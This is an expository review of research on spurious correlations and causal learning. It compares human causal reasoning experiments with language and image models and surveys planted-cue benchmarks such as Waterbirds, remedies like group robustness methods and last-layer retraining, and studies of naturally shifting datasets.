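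Similar results appear outside well-off American families. In a causal learning task with 435 participants (Wente, 2017), low-income Peruvian children and adults generally performed like middle-class Americans, though low-income American children showed some differences.

But the blicket box is much simpler than a hospital. It has almost no random noise, and the experimenter chooses the demonstrations and tells the children that some blocks make it go. If each block may or may not be a cause, two blocks allow four possibilities, while 10,000 features allow 2 to the power of 10,000, a number with over 3,000 digits. *Bayes and blickets* (Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can learn from a few observations because they already know roughly which causal relations are likely and how they work, though such knowledge helps only when it is correct.

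Even in a simple system, adults find it hard to discover that an effect needs two causes at once, at least when they only watch a limited set of demonstrations. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026) let adults choose their own tests on a modified blicket detector. Choosing the tests substantially improved their reasoning about two-cause rules, although they still needed more tests for these than for rules in which one cause was enough.

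### Whether people treat causes and effects differently

A learner who stores only correlations treats smoking and fever alike, as clues to pneumonia, whereas a causal learner should treat smoking as a possible cause and fever as an effect. In *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, Waldmann and Holyoak (1992) tested whether people make this distinction.

The test uses an effect called *blocking*. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will learn little about a light that later appears with the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this because the tone already predicts the shock, which leaves no error to learn from. Blocking also makes sense for a causal learner if the cues are possible causes, because someone who has never seen the light without the tone can't know whether the light does anything. This doubt doesn't arise if the cues are possible effects.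 A virus can make a patient both pale and underweight, so the paleness is no reason to doubt that the virus is also linked to low weight.

Waldmann and Holyoak showed 24 students in Frankfurt descriptions of fictitious people, one at a time. Half the students answered yes or no to whether each person had a new viral disease that affects people's appearance. The other half saw the same descriptions and answered yes or no to whether the person's appearance would cause an emotional response in observers. In the first 48 cases, pale skin predicted the answer perfectly. In the next 96, every pale person was also underweight. The students then rated whether each feature was an effect of the disease, or a cause of the emotional response, from −10 (definitely not) to +10 (definitely).

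Students who took the features as causes rated low weight far below pale skin. They still rated it above features unrelated to the answer, so they seem to have been unsure about it rather than dismissing it. Students who took the features as symptoms rated low weight closer to pale skin, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. With 12 students in a group, that is weak evidence of no difference, but the contrast between the groups was clear.

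Shanks and Lopez (1996), in *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, disputed the finding. They identified several flaws in the procedure and ran three experiments that led them to the opposite conclusion. Waldmann and Walker (2005) reported three more experiments, in which people did distinguish causes from effects, but did so best when the task was undemanding and the causal story convincing. This would explain why the results conflict, and it suggests that busy people reading about unfamiliar cases may fall back on correlations, as a model does.

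Waldmann and Holyoak also argue that people prefer to store knowledge in the direction from cause to effect. They cite a 1982 review by Eddy, which found that doctors tend to use the probability of a symptom given a disease even when they need the probability of the disease given the symptom. In the pneumonia table from the first section, 80% of pneumonia patients have a fever but only 50% of feverish patients have pneumonia, so a doctor who confuses the two numbers will overdiagnose pneumonia.

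The preference helps when the disease becomes more common. During the epidemic in that table, the share of pneumonia patients who have fever stays at 80%, while the share of feverish patients who have pneumonia rises from 50% to 80%. A doctor who remembers the first figure and tracks how common pneumonia is can work out the second, while a doctor who remembers only the second has to relearn it.

### Signs that exist only in the clinician's mind

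Causal beliefs can also distort what people see. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws human figures and a clinician infers the patient's personality from them. Of the clinicians the Chapmans asked, 91% said that suspicious people draw unusual eyes, and 82% said that a large head indicates intelligence (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). Many earlier studies had found no such relations.

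The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as "suspicious of other people". They paired the statements and drawings so that the two were uncorrelated, but the students still reported the same signs as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with inkblot tests and homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. Students again reported the signs that clinicians favoured, although these were also uncorrelated with homosexuality in the data.

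Watts and colleagues attribute these errors to associations of ideas, such as the link between suspicion and wide, watchful eyes. Such an association is not quite a causal belief, and the experiments do not separate the two. But people can easily make up a causal story for each sign, and the story may make them less willing to give up the sign.

Training does not reliably prevent people from seeing false links. In 1976 Dowling and Graham paired the scales of a personality questionnaire with ten descriptions of behaviour, again with no real relation between them. Undergraduates saw false links for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine. People may make this mistake partly because they remember cases that fit. To judge whether the full moon brings crime, they would need to count full-moon nights with and without crime,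 and other nights with and without crime, but they mostly recall the full-moon nights with crime.

These experiments make it harder to compare people with models. A clinician who relies on how patients draw eyes will do no worse at a new hospital, because the sign was useless at the old one too. Stable performance across hospitals may therefore mean that a person has found real causes or never learned from the data. Relying on a useless sign is also one way to do worse than a formula, as clinicians often did in the comparisons that Meehl began.

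### Reasoning from known causes

People make mistakes even when someone tells them the causes. Suppose it rains on half of mornings and a sprinkler runs on half, independently. Either one always wets the grass, and nothing else does. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is 2/3. Learning that the sprinkler was off raises it to 1, and learning that it was on lowers it to 1/2. Psychologists call this drop *explaining away*, because one cause accounts for the effect and leaves less reason to believe in the other.

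Rottman and Hastie found in their 2014 review that people often explain away too little or not at all. People also make *Markov violations*. Even when told that two causes are independent, they judge one to be more likely when the other is present, as if a sprinkler being on were a reason to expect rain.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 New York University undergraduates on problems of this kind. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect in a short story about the weather, the economy or society. The researchers asked for 11 probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely one cause was when the effect and the other cause were present. In the rain example, the gap between the sprinkler-off and sprinkler-on answers is 50 points. The students' gap was about 10 points, and most models'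 gaps were much larger. Unlike the students, most models also treated the causes as independent.

The students' small gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the stories gave no figures for how strong the causes were. Dettki and colleagues fitted everyone's answers with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either. If b and both strengths are 0.5 and each cause is present half the time, the correct gap is only 6 points. The fitted values suggest that students did think along these lines. They gave more weight than most models did to causes that the story left out, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, treated the two stated causes as almost the whole explanation. Allowing for unknown causes is sensible in a real hospital.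 It doesn't excuse the Markov violations so easily, since the stories presented the two causes as independent.

Older models were less consistent. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) found strong explaining away in GPT-4o and none in GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro, which may have relied on association. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, later found explaining away in 27 of 30 models, 24 of which showed it more strongly than people did.

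To test the effect of wording, Dettki and colleagues also replaced meaningful names with random strings of letters and added irrelevant sentences. These changes should make no difference to someone who reasons from the causal structure, but the irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it.

In all these problems the prompt states the causal links. Language models have more trouble when they must find the links themselves. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave three models medical scenarios with no evidence of an effect. In a typical scenario of this type, 40% of patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40% of those who don't. All three models regularly inferred a causal link. In the blicket task that Richards and colleagues gave to adults, some of the best language models came close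 to human accuracy but often chose less informative tests. Like people, they also had trouble with effects that need two causes.

### People and image models on altered pictures

Experiments with pictures test robustness more directly, because the same people or models can judge both ordinary and altered images. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three neural networks on twelve kinds of distortion, such as visual noise and low contrast. People did better on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others, even on a different type of noise that looks much the same to a person.

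Two years later Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on a newer set collected in a similar way. The people were about equally accurate on both, while every model did worse on the new photographs. By 2021 the best models matched or beat people on most of the altered images that Geirhos and colleagues tried. People saw each picture only briefly, which limited their scores. The most successful models had trained on far more images than the earlier ones, but they still made different mistakes from people.

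Newer work has tried to bring models' similarity judgements closer to people's. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a test in which people and models pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

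Cognitive scientists had collected millions of human choices of this kind, but for only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on so few images would have learned their peculiarities and become worse at other tasks. The researchers therefore kept a large model fixed and trained a small added component to reproduce the human choices. The combined model made millions of similar choices about a million new images, which the researchers used to retrain other models. The retrained models agreed with people much more often. They were also better at learning a category from one example and at classifying images of an unfamiliar type.

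That comparison is between each model and its earlier version, so it does not show how far either is from human performance. It does weaken the claim that people's robustness must come from causal reasoning, because the models became more robust by learning from human choices that contained nothing explicit about what causes what. The choices contained information about which things are alike, such as that a fox and a cat are both mammals. People may recognise a distorted image of a fox largely because they have good categories and long experience of bad light, fog and dirty windows.

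### Professionals in unfamiliar places

Experiments with blocks or photographs of foxes can't show how a radiologist would do at a new hospital. A good test would give the same radiologists comparable scans from their own hospital and from one where they have never worked, then check their diagnoses against biopsies or later illness. None of the experiments above did this. Their participants were mostly children, students and volunteers, and the Chapmans' clinicians reported their beliefs about signs without having to diagnose new patients. This research therefore gives little support to the claim that experts stay accurate in unfamiliar institutions, though the claim may be plausible.

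Unlike a fixed model, radiologists can notice that a scanner is unfamiliar, ask a colleague about it and ignore a metal token at the edge of the film. But they can also bring old expectations with them. A doctor who moves to a hospital without knowing that pneumonia is more common there will underestimate the risk of it in feverish patients, just as an uncorrected model would.

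## Laboratory experiments with planted spurious correlations

When a model does badly at a new hospital, the patients, the scanners and the record-keeping may all have changed, so it is hard to tell which cue caused the errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They add a colour, mark or background that matches the label in most training images, break the match in the test images and measure how far accuracy falls. Since they change little else, the fall shows how much the model relied on the planted cue.

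### Coloured digits and Waterbirds

Arjovsky and colleagues built the coloured digits described earlier to test invariant risk minimisation, and the images have since become a standard benchmark. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a program flips a quarter of the labels before it chooses the colours.

Because colour is based on the label after flipping, it matches the label in 85% of the training images overall, while shape can match it in no more than about 75%. Any method that only minimises training error therefore has to use colour. We can infer little from its failure at test about tasks in which the stable feature is good enough by itself.

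The Waterbirds task plants a correlation between the type of bird in an image and the background. To make the images, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds in the 4,795 training images are on water and most landbirds are on land, but about 5% of the images, the minority images, break this pattern. The model has to name the type of bird, and the bird alone always determines the correct answer. Bird type and background together define four groups, and researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that a model with ordinary training classified only 60% of the minority images correctly.

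### Cues too faint to see

A cue can help a model predict even when people can't see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this in four steps.

1. Take a photograph of a dog and a trained classifier, and change the pixels by tiny amounts until the classifier's answer becomes "cat".
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
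3. Do the same to the rest of the training set, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified the ordinary photographs well, although its training set looked mislabelled to a person. In one version of the experiment, every dog got the same wrong label, so visible shape predicted the training labels, but a network that relied on shape would have misclassified the ordinary photographs. The network must have learned from the faint changes, and the same faint patterns must occur in real pictures of cats.

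These patterns in real images resemble the weak features in the model by Tsipras and colleagues. They are stable across ordinary photographs, so they aren't spurious there, but someone who alters the pixels on purpose can reverse them. Different networks also seem to use the same patterns, since network designs that learned more from the altered images were easier to fool with attacks made for another network.

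The patterns don't explain every such attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirmed that networks trained on the images that look mislabelled do well on ordinary ones. But it also describes attacks that exploit a weakness in one particular network rather than a pattern in the data.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) planted weak cues by adding a second layer of 784 pixels to each image of a handwritten digit. Each added pixel was either off or very faintly on, and independently matched the label in 55% of images in one training environment and 60% in the other. A single pixel was nearly useless, but a majority vote of 784 pixels that are each right 55% of the time is right more than 99% of the time. When the researchers reversed every pixel at test time, accuracy fell to 0%. The trained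 network therefore behaved much as the arithmetic of many weak predictors implies, at least when all the predictors reverse together.

### Why a sufficient feature is not enough

When shape is right only 75% of the time, using colour can make a model more accurate. In Waterbirds, the bird is enough to classify the image, so it is harder to explain why a model uses the background. Nagarajan and colleagues studied this question with the simplest case they could find.

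Suppose a model classifies animals as cows or camels using two scores. The shape score is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the background score is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand. The model computes a weighted sum of the scores and classifies the animal as a cow if the sum is positive. Under some conditions, ordinary training on data like these eventually finds the *max-margin* boundary, the one that is farthest from the nearest training example. When the data contain only the four combinations of animal and background, that boundary depends on shape alone, even if 99% of cows are on grass, so in theory the model should ignore the background. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why real models use the background anyway.

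The first is *geometric skew*, a difference between the two groups in how hard they are to classify by the stable feature alone. Cows vary in shape score because some are half hidden or face away from the camera. The more cows a group contains, the harder its hardest one is likely to be, so the large group of cows on grass includes harder cases than the small group of cows on sand.

Suppose the hardest animal on its usual background has a shape score of only 0.2 in the right direction, while the hardest on an unusual background scores 1. A boundary based on shape alone passes within 0.2 of the nearest example. Weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background widen that gap to 0.56, so training produces those weights instead. The background helps classify the difficult animals on their usual backgrounds, and the few exceptions have shape scores high enough to outweigh the misleading background.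 But if the backgrounds switch at test, the model misclassifies every animal with a shape score below 0.4. If the exceptions had also included an animal that scored 0.2, the best weight on the background would have been zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved limits on the size of this effect. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by the stable features alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. The weight on the background then lies between

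1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. As exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1, a weight large enough for a change of background to reverse many answers. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole set, r is 1 and the upper limit is 0. The researchers measured how the required weights grow with the size of the dataset, for both digits and photographs, but did not prove that the weights must grow.

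The second reason, *statistical skew*, is that exceptions are outnumbered. This slows training down even when every cow has the same shape score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and at the start every example affects them about equally. If the background matches the animal in 90% of images, 90 examples increase the background's weight for every 10 that decrease it, so it grows 80% as fast as the weight on shape. Later steps should remove the background's weight, but examples that the model already classifies correctly have less and less effect, so the correction takes an extremely long time.

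For the four-point example, Nagarajan and colleagues worked out the weights exactly. If the background matches in a share p of the images, then after training for a time t the weight on background divided by the weight on shape is

(M − E) / (M + E)

Here M = ln(1 + 2pt) comes from the matching images and E = ln(1 + 2qt) from the exceptions, whose share is q = 1 − p.

| Training time t | Ratio if background matches in 60% of images | Ratio if it matches in 90% |
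|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A ratio below 1 causes no errors in clear cases, because shape still decides the answer. But at a ratio of 0.26, the model classifies a half-hidden cow on sand with a shape score of 0.2 as a camel. Training ten times longer would correct this mistake, but even training 10,000 times longer would leave some weight on the background.

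### Tests on images and medical data

Nagarajan and colleagues used duplicate images to separate the two skews in real networks. They made two copies of each digit, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that didn't, and repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new hard cases, so the geometry stays the same and only the statistical skew grows. The network trained with the repeats relied more on the cue, and a similar test on small photographs had the same result. In the photographs, even the network trained without repeats relied on the cue a little, and the researchers suspect this has causes specific to neural networks.

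They also drew coloured lines across photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind had its own combination of colours, which appeared in half of its training images. When the test images broke the link between colours and objects, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 72.5%.

Accuracy fell further in an experiment in which colour had nothing to do with the label. The researchers tinted 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. On test photographs that were all greenish, accuracy was about 58%, down from 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Their informal explanation is that each tinted picture contains a blue copy and a green copy of the photograph, and the tint determines which is brighter. Adding the copies gives the same picture under either tint, but subtracting green from blue gives a normal picture if the tint is bluish and a photographic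 negative if it is greenish. If a network relies partly on this difference, its cues will therefore reverse when the tint changes. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training photographs were greenish.

This experiment shows that a spurious correlation can involve a combination of many features. The unstable cue combined thousands of pixels, so a check for links between tint and animal would have found none.

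The same two skews affect models that use ordinary measurements. Nagarajan and colleagues took data on the height, weight and habits of 1,892 people and trained a linear model to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. On the original data, the model classified every test case correctly and gave almost no weight to public transport use. The researchers then selected training cases so that public transport use matched the label for 581 people and not for 10. A model trained on these cases was right for 99.5% of test cases that fitted the pattern and 57.2% of those that didn't, although the data still contained the information that had allowed perfect accuracy.

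### How easily a model can extract a cue

Some cues are also easier for a network to pick up than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease a cue's *availability*, and uses *predictivity* for how reliably the cue indicates the label. The paper reports tests on artificial data with two features, one more predictive and the other more available. Linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature, but adding just one layer of nonlinear units, the basic ingredient of a neural network, made the model rely on it too much. A network may therefore rely on the worse predictor because it is easier to compute.

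In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) varied how easily a network could learn a spurious cue (its availability) while keeping the cue 100% predictive in training. Hidayat placed black digits on small photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so that the background always revealed the digit. To use this cue, a small network had to memorise only 10 backgrounds when each digit had one, but 640 when each had 64. At test time, Hidayat swapped the sets between digits.

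| Backgrounds per digit | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 71.3% |
| 32 | over 91% |

As the backgrounds became harder to memorise, the network came to rely on the digits. Two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% with eight backgrounds, perhaps because they could memorise more. Averaging eight small networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, but helped little when there were few backgrounds. Training with a different standard measure of error cut the small network's accuracy at eight backgrounds by 33 percentage points, so the exact thresholds mean little outside this experiment.

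In 2026 researchers extended the idea to language models with a measure called *feature strength*. They chose 37 features of text, such as whether a passage is in Spanish, contains code or makes a false claim. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier to distinguish passages that had both from passages that had neither, such as Spanish code from English prose, so either feature alone predicted the training labels perfectly. They then tested the classifier on passages with only one of the features, in this case Spanish prose and English code, to see which feature it had learned.

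The outcomes were regular enough that the researchers could give each feature a single rating, like a chess player's, and use the difference between two ratings to predict which feature would win and by how much. They tested the ratings on pairs they had not used to calculate them. The ratings predicted the winner correctly in 92.4% of pairs when the researchers retrained the whole language model (*fine-tuning*), and in 96.5% of pairs for *probes*, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input and leave the model unchanged.

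A feature's ratings for probes and for fine-tuning were only weakly related. For probes, strength mostly reflected how far a feature moves the model's average internal activity. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and flattery were among the weakest. Someone who trains a lie detector on examples that also differ in language may therefore get a language detector. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually helped with fine-tuning but hardly affected probes.

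A single rating per feature doesn't always predict which feature a model will learn. A model fine-tuned on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The general pattern seems more reliable than any particular rating, but the main tests used one small model and passages written by another language model, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

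### Reweighting groups

If 5% of the images in a dataset break the pattern, a developer can count each of them 19 times so that both groups have equal influence. This removes the statistical skew, but Nagarajan points out in slides on the work that it leaves the geometric skew in place, because copies of easy examples are still easy. In the example with cows and camels, the max-margin weight on the background would still be 0.67.

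Nagarajan and colleagues suggest treating the geometric skew by requiring a larger margin for the minority. If the required margin is five times as large for rare examples as for common ones, the best weight on the background in the example becomes exactly zero. With a factor of ten, the model would start to treat grass as evidence of a camel. The right factor depends on the data, and a developer has to know which examples belong to the minority. Only one of their proposed remedies, a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression, doesn't require this knowledge. It makes training approach the max-margin boundary much faster and so reduces the statistical skew.

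Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises error in the worst group by adjusting each group's influence during training. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, the method raised minority accuracy on Waterbirds from 60% to 83% when every training image had a group label. When only some images had group labels, the standard version did no better than ordinary training, while a version modified to allow for the missing labels reached about 65%.

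### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network processes an image in layers, and its last layer adds up the features that the earlier layers computed. If the earlier layers have learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, the model's errors may come only from how the last layer weights those features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether retraining only the last layer would correct the errors.

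1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take labelled images that the network hasn't trained on, and select equal numbers from all four groups.
3. Run these images through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features, and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

The developers keep every image from the smallest group and draw random samples from the others. They repeat this ten times and average the resulting weights.

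Retraining the last layer gave 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while retraining a larger block of layers gave 90.7%. Even a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% once its last layer was retrained on Waterbirds, so its earlier layers evidently already contained the information needed to recognise the birds.

The method still needs group labels, but for far fewer images than reweighting the whole training set does. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the usual practice of retraining on half of the validation images and using the other half to choose the settings, with group labels for both halves.

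High accuracy in every group doesn't prove that the network ignores the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. It then examines which features the new last layer uses and questions whether retraining removes all the unwanted ones. A new last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers have computed, so it can't separate bird from background if those layers have mixed the two.

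### Generative classifiers

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tried to avoid shortcuts without group labels. An ordinary classifier learns P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, whereas a *generative classifier* learns P(X|Y), what images with each label look like. It then chooses the label that makes the given image most probable, allowing for how common each label is.

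For photographs, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are behind many image generators. To classify a bird, they added noise to its photograph and had the model remove it twice, once assuming the picture showed a waterbird and once assuming it showed a landbird. They chose the label that gave the smaller error. They repeated this with many samples of noise, which makes the method very slow.

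The idea is that an ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background predicts most of its training labels, whereas a model of whole images has to represent the bird as well. On Waterbirds, the whole-image model had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary classifier. Neither network was pretrained on other images, which probably explains why the ordinary classifier scored so much lower than in the other experiments.

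Li and colleagues also tested rival explanations. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On a dataset of online comments, adding the task of modelling the text without reference to the label made no difference either. But the learning signal from comments that fitted the spurious pattern soon faded in the ordinary classifier, while it stayed strong in the generative one. On this dataset, the generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%.

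The method's advantage depends on the data. In a simulation with one stable feature, a planted cue that was right 90% of the time and 1,024 noise features, a simple generative method almost ignored the cue after 16 training cases, while ordinary logistic regression needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the stable feature four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training data and on data that differed from it. The generative method favours the features that agree most consistently with the label, so it would probably help little on the coloured digits, where colour is the most consistent feature.

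The table compares the remedies on Waterbirds. The starting points differ because the researchers used different networks and training, so only the change within each row is a fair comparison.

| Remedy | Minority accuracy before | After | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising error in the worst group | 60% | 83% | For all training images |
| Retraining the last layer | 72.9% | 92.6% | For a smaller, separate set |
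| Balancing only the two types of bird | 32.2% | 31.6% | None |
| Generative classifier | 32.2% | 79.4% | None |

The third row comes from Li and colleagues, who applied the balancing step of last-layer retraining without labels for each bird's background. This brought no improvement, which suggests that much of the method's success depends on the group labels.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

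Labels can also carry a spurious correlation. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weaker model, the teacher, labels a large set of new examples, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, much as the chess networks outplayed the people they had learned from. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* whether this still happens when some groups are rare.

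In a linear model of the problem, Liu and colleagues calculated how much error group imbalance adds for the teacher and the student. Let a be the share of minority cases in the teacher's training data, and b their share in the new data that the teacher labels. If teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, then on test data with equal groups, the imbalance adds (0.5 − a)² to the teacher's error and (b − a)² to the student's, both multiplied by the same constant.

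| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in new data | Added to teacher's error | Added to student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A student that ignores the background in effect learns the teacher's average answer over the new data. This average is most reliable when the new data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data. The student also makes fewer random errors than the teacher, so it can still outperform the teacher in the third row. In the fourth row, it can do worse than the teacher if the groups differ enough, no matter how much new data it gets.

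On Waterbirds and three other image datasets, students of a biased teacher improved most over the teacher when the new images were as unbalanced as the teacher's training images, and less as the new images became more balanced. This goes against the usual advice to balance the data. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, more balance in the new images helped.

When the two shares differ, Liu and colleagues recommend training the student once more on only the images it is most confident about, with a gentler penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. This needs no group labels, and it improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and group shares. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% of its previous value.

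### From planted cues to real data

Experimenters decide how well a planted cue predicts the label, how many exceptions the training data contain and whether the cue reverses in the test data. A fall from 83% to 58% therefore depends on those choices as much as on the network. Nagarajan and colleagues note that researchers can measure and change the cue in artificial datasets, but often cannot tell what the spurious feature is in realistic ones.

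Real data can also contain several shortcuts at once, including some that nobody planted. Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, found that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in the images. A remedy that relies on those labels cannot correct the correlations they miss. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet, where image models treat a watermark as a sign of a cardboard carton. Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

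Researchers still disagree about how common such cues are in practice. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations* (2025) argues that averaging accuracy over all the test data hides these shortcuts, because in some parts of the data, occasionally more than half of it, models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

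## Studies of datasets that shift naturally

Researchers need data that changed naturally to find out how often real correlations mislead models. They train models on some hospitals, states or camera sites, test them on others, and see which models stay accurate. In most of these studies, ordinary training on every available feature has done best on average, which is surprising given the many failures in laboratory tests.

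### Accuracy on the line

Suppose researchers train many models on the same data and plot each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. If the better models are better because of shortcuts, they should do worse than the others in the new environment. In the earlier example with two cues, a model that follows the 90/10 cue in a share w of the conflicts scores 80 + 10w per cent in the training environment and 80 − 70w per cent in the new one. Such models would lie on a line that slopes steeply downwards.

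In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported the opposite pattern on many benchmarks. Models that did better in-distribution also did better out-of-distribution, and plotting one score against the other gave points close to a rising straight line, a pattern now called *accuracy on the line*. Many researchers have read this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues dispute that reading in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*.

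The line is straight only after researchers convert each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If every model loses half a unit on this scale, one with 84% accuracy falls to 69% and one with 98% falls to about 93%. Both get worse, but their order stays the same. The pattern therefore shows which model to prefer but gives little indication of how much accuracy it will lose. On the tumour slides in *WILDS*, for example, the correlation across models is 0.99 at one unseen hospital and about 0.8 at another, yet the model described in the first section lost 23 points when it was used at a different hospital.

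The pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. In 2023 Damien Teney and colleagues used a more varied set of models and found weak or negative correlations on some real datasets.

### Ordinary training against special methods

If shortcuts were the main reason for lost accuracy, methods designed to avoid them should beat ordinary training. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested this in 2020 with DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several environments. One dataset, PACS, shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a researcher can train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth. Another, Terra Incognita, contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in four places.

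No method, including invariant risk minimisation, consistently beat ordinary training. Later comparisons had similar results on *WILDS* and on TableShift, a benchmark that Josh Gardner and colleagues published in 2023 for tabular data, which have one row per case and one column per feature. In such comparisons, researchers usually choose each method's settings using only data from the training environments, as developers must when they have no labelled cases from the place where they will use the model.

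Some of these methods had done well on data with planted cues. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that they work well on coloured digits and Waterbirds because the spurious signal there is simple and shifts strongly, whereas the shifts in collections like DomainBed are subtle and spread over many dimensions. Even on coloured digits the advantage can be small. In a milder version of that task, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by 3 percentage points with 500 training images (72% against 69%) and by only 1 point with 2,000.

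In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) blame two problems that also appear in the mathematical results. The first is that the invariant features usually can't be identified from the training environments, and the second is that those features may predict poorly where someone wants to use the model.

### Sixteen prediction tasks about people

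When a method that searches for causal features predicts poorly, the features may be unhelpful, or the method may have failed to find them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causal features by hand. They studied 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting whether a person has a job, votes, receives food stamps or dies in hospital. Each dataset divides naturally into environments, and they tested models on environments left out of training.

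Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and then sorted the features.

- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones. They also include features that influence the outcome but may be influenced by it in return, and features that plausibly influence it.
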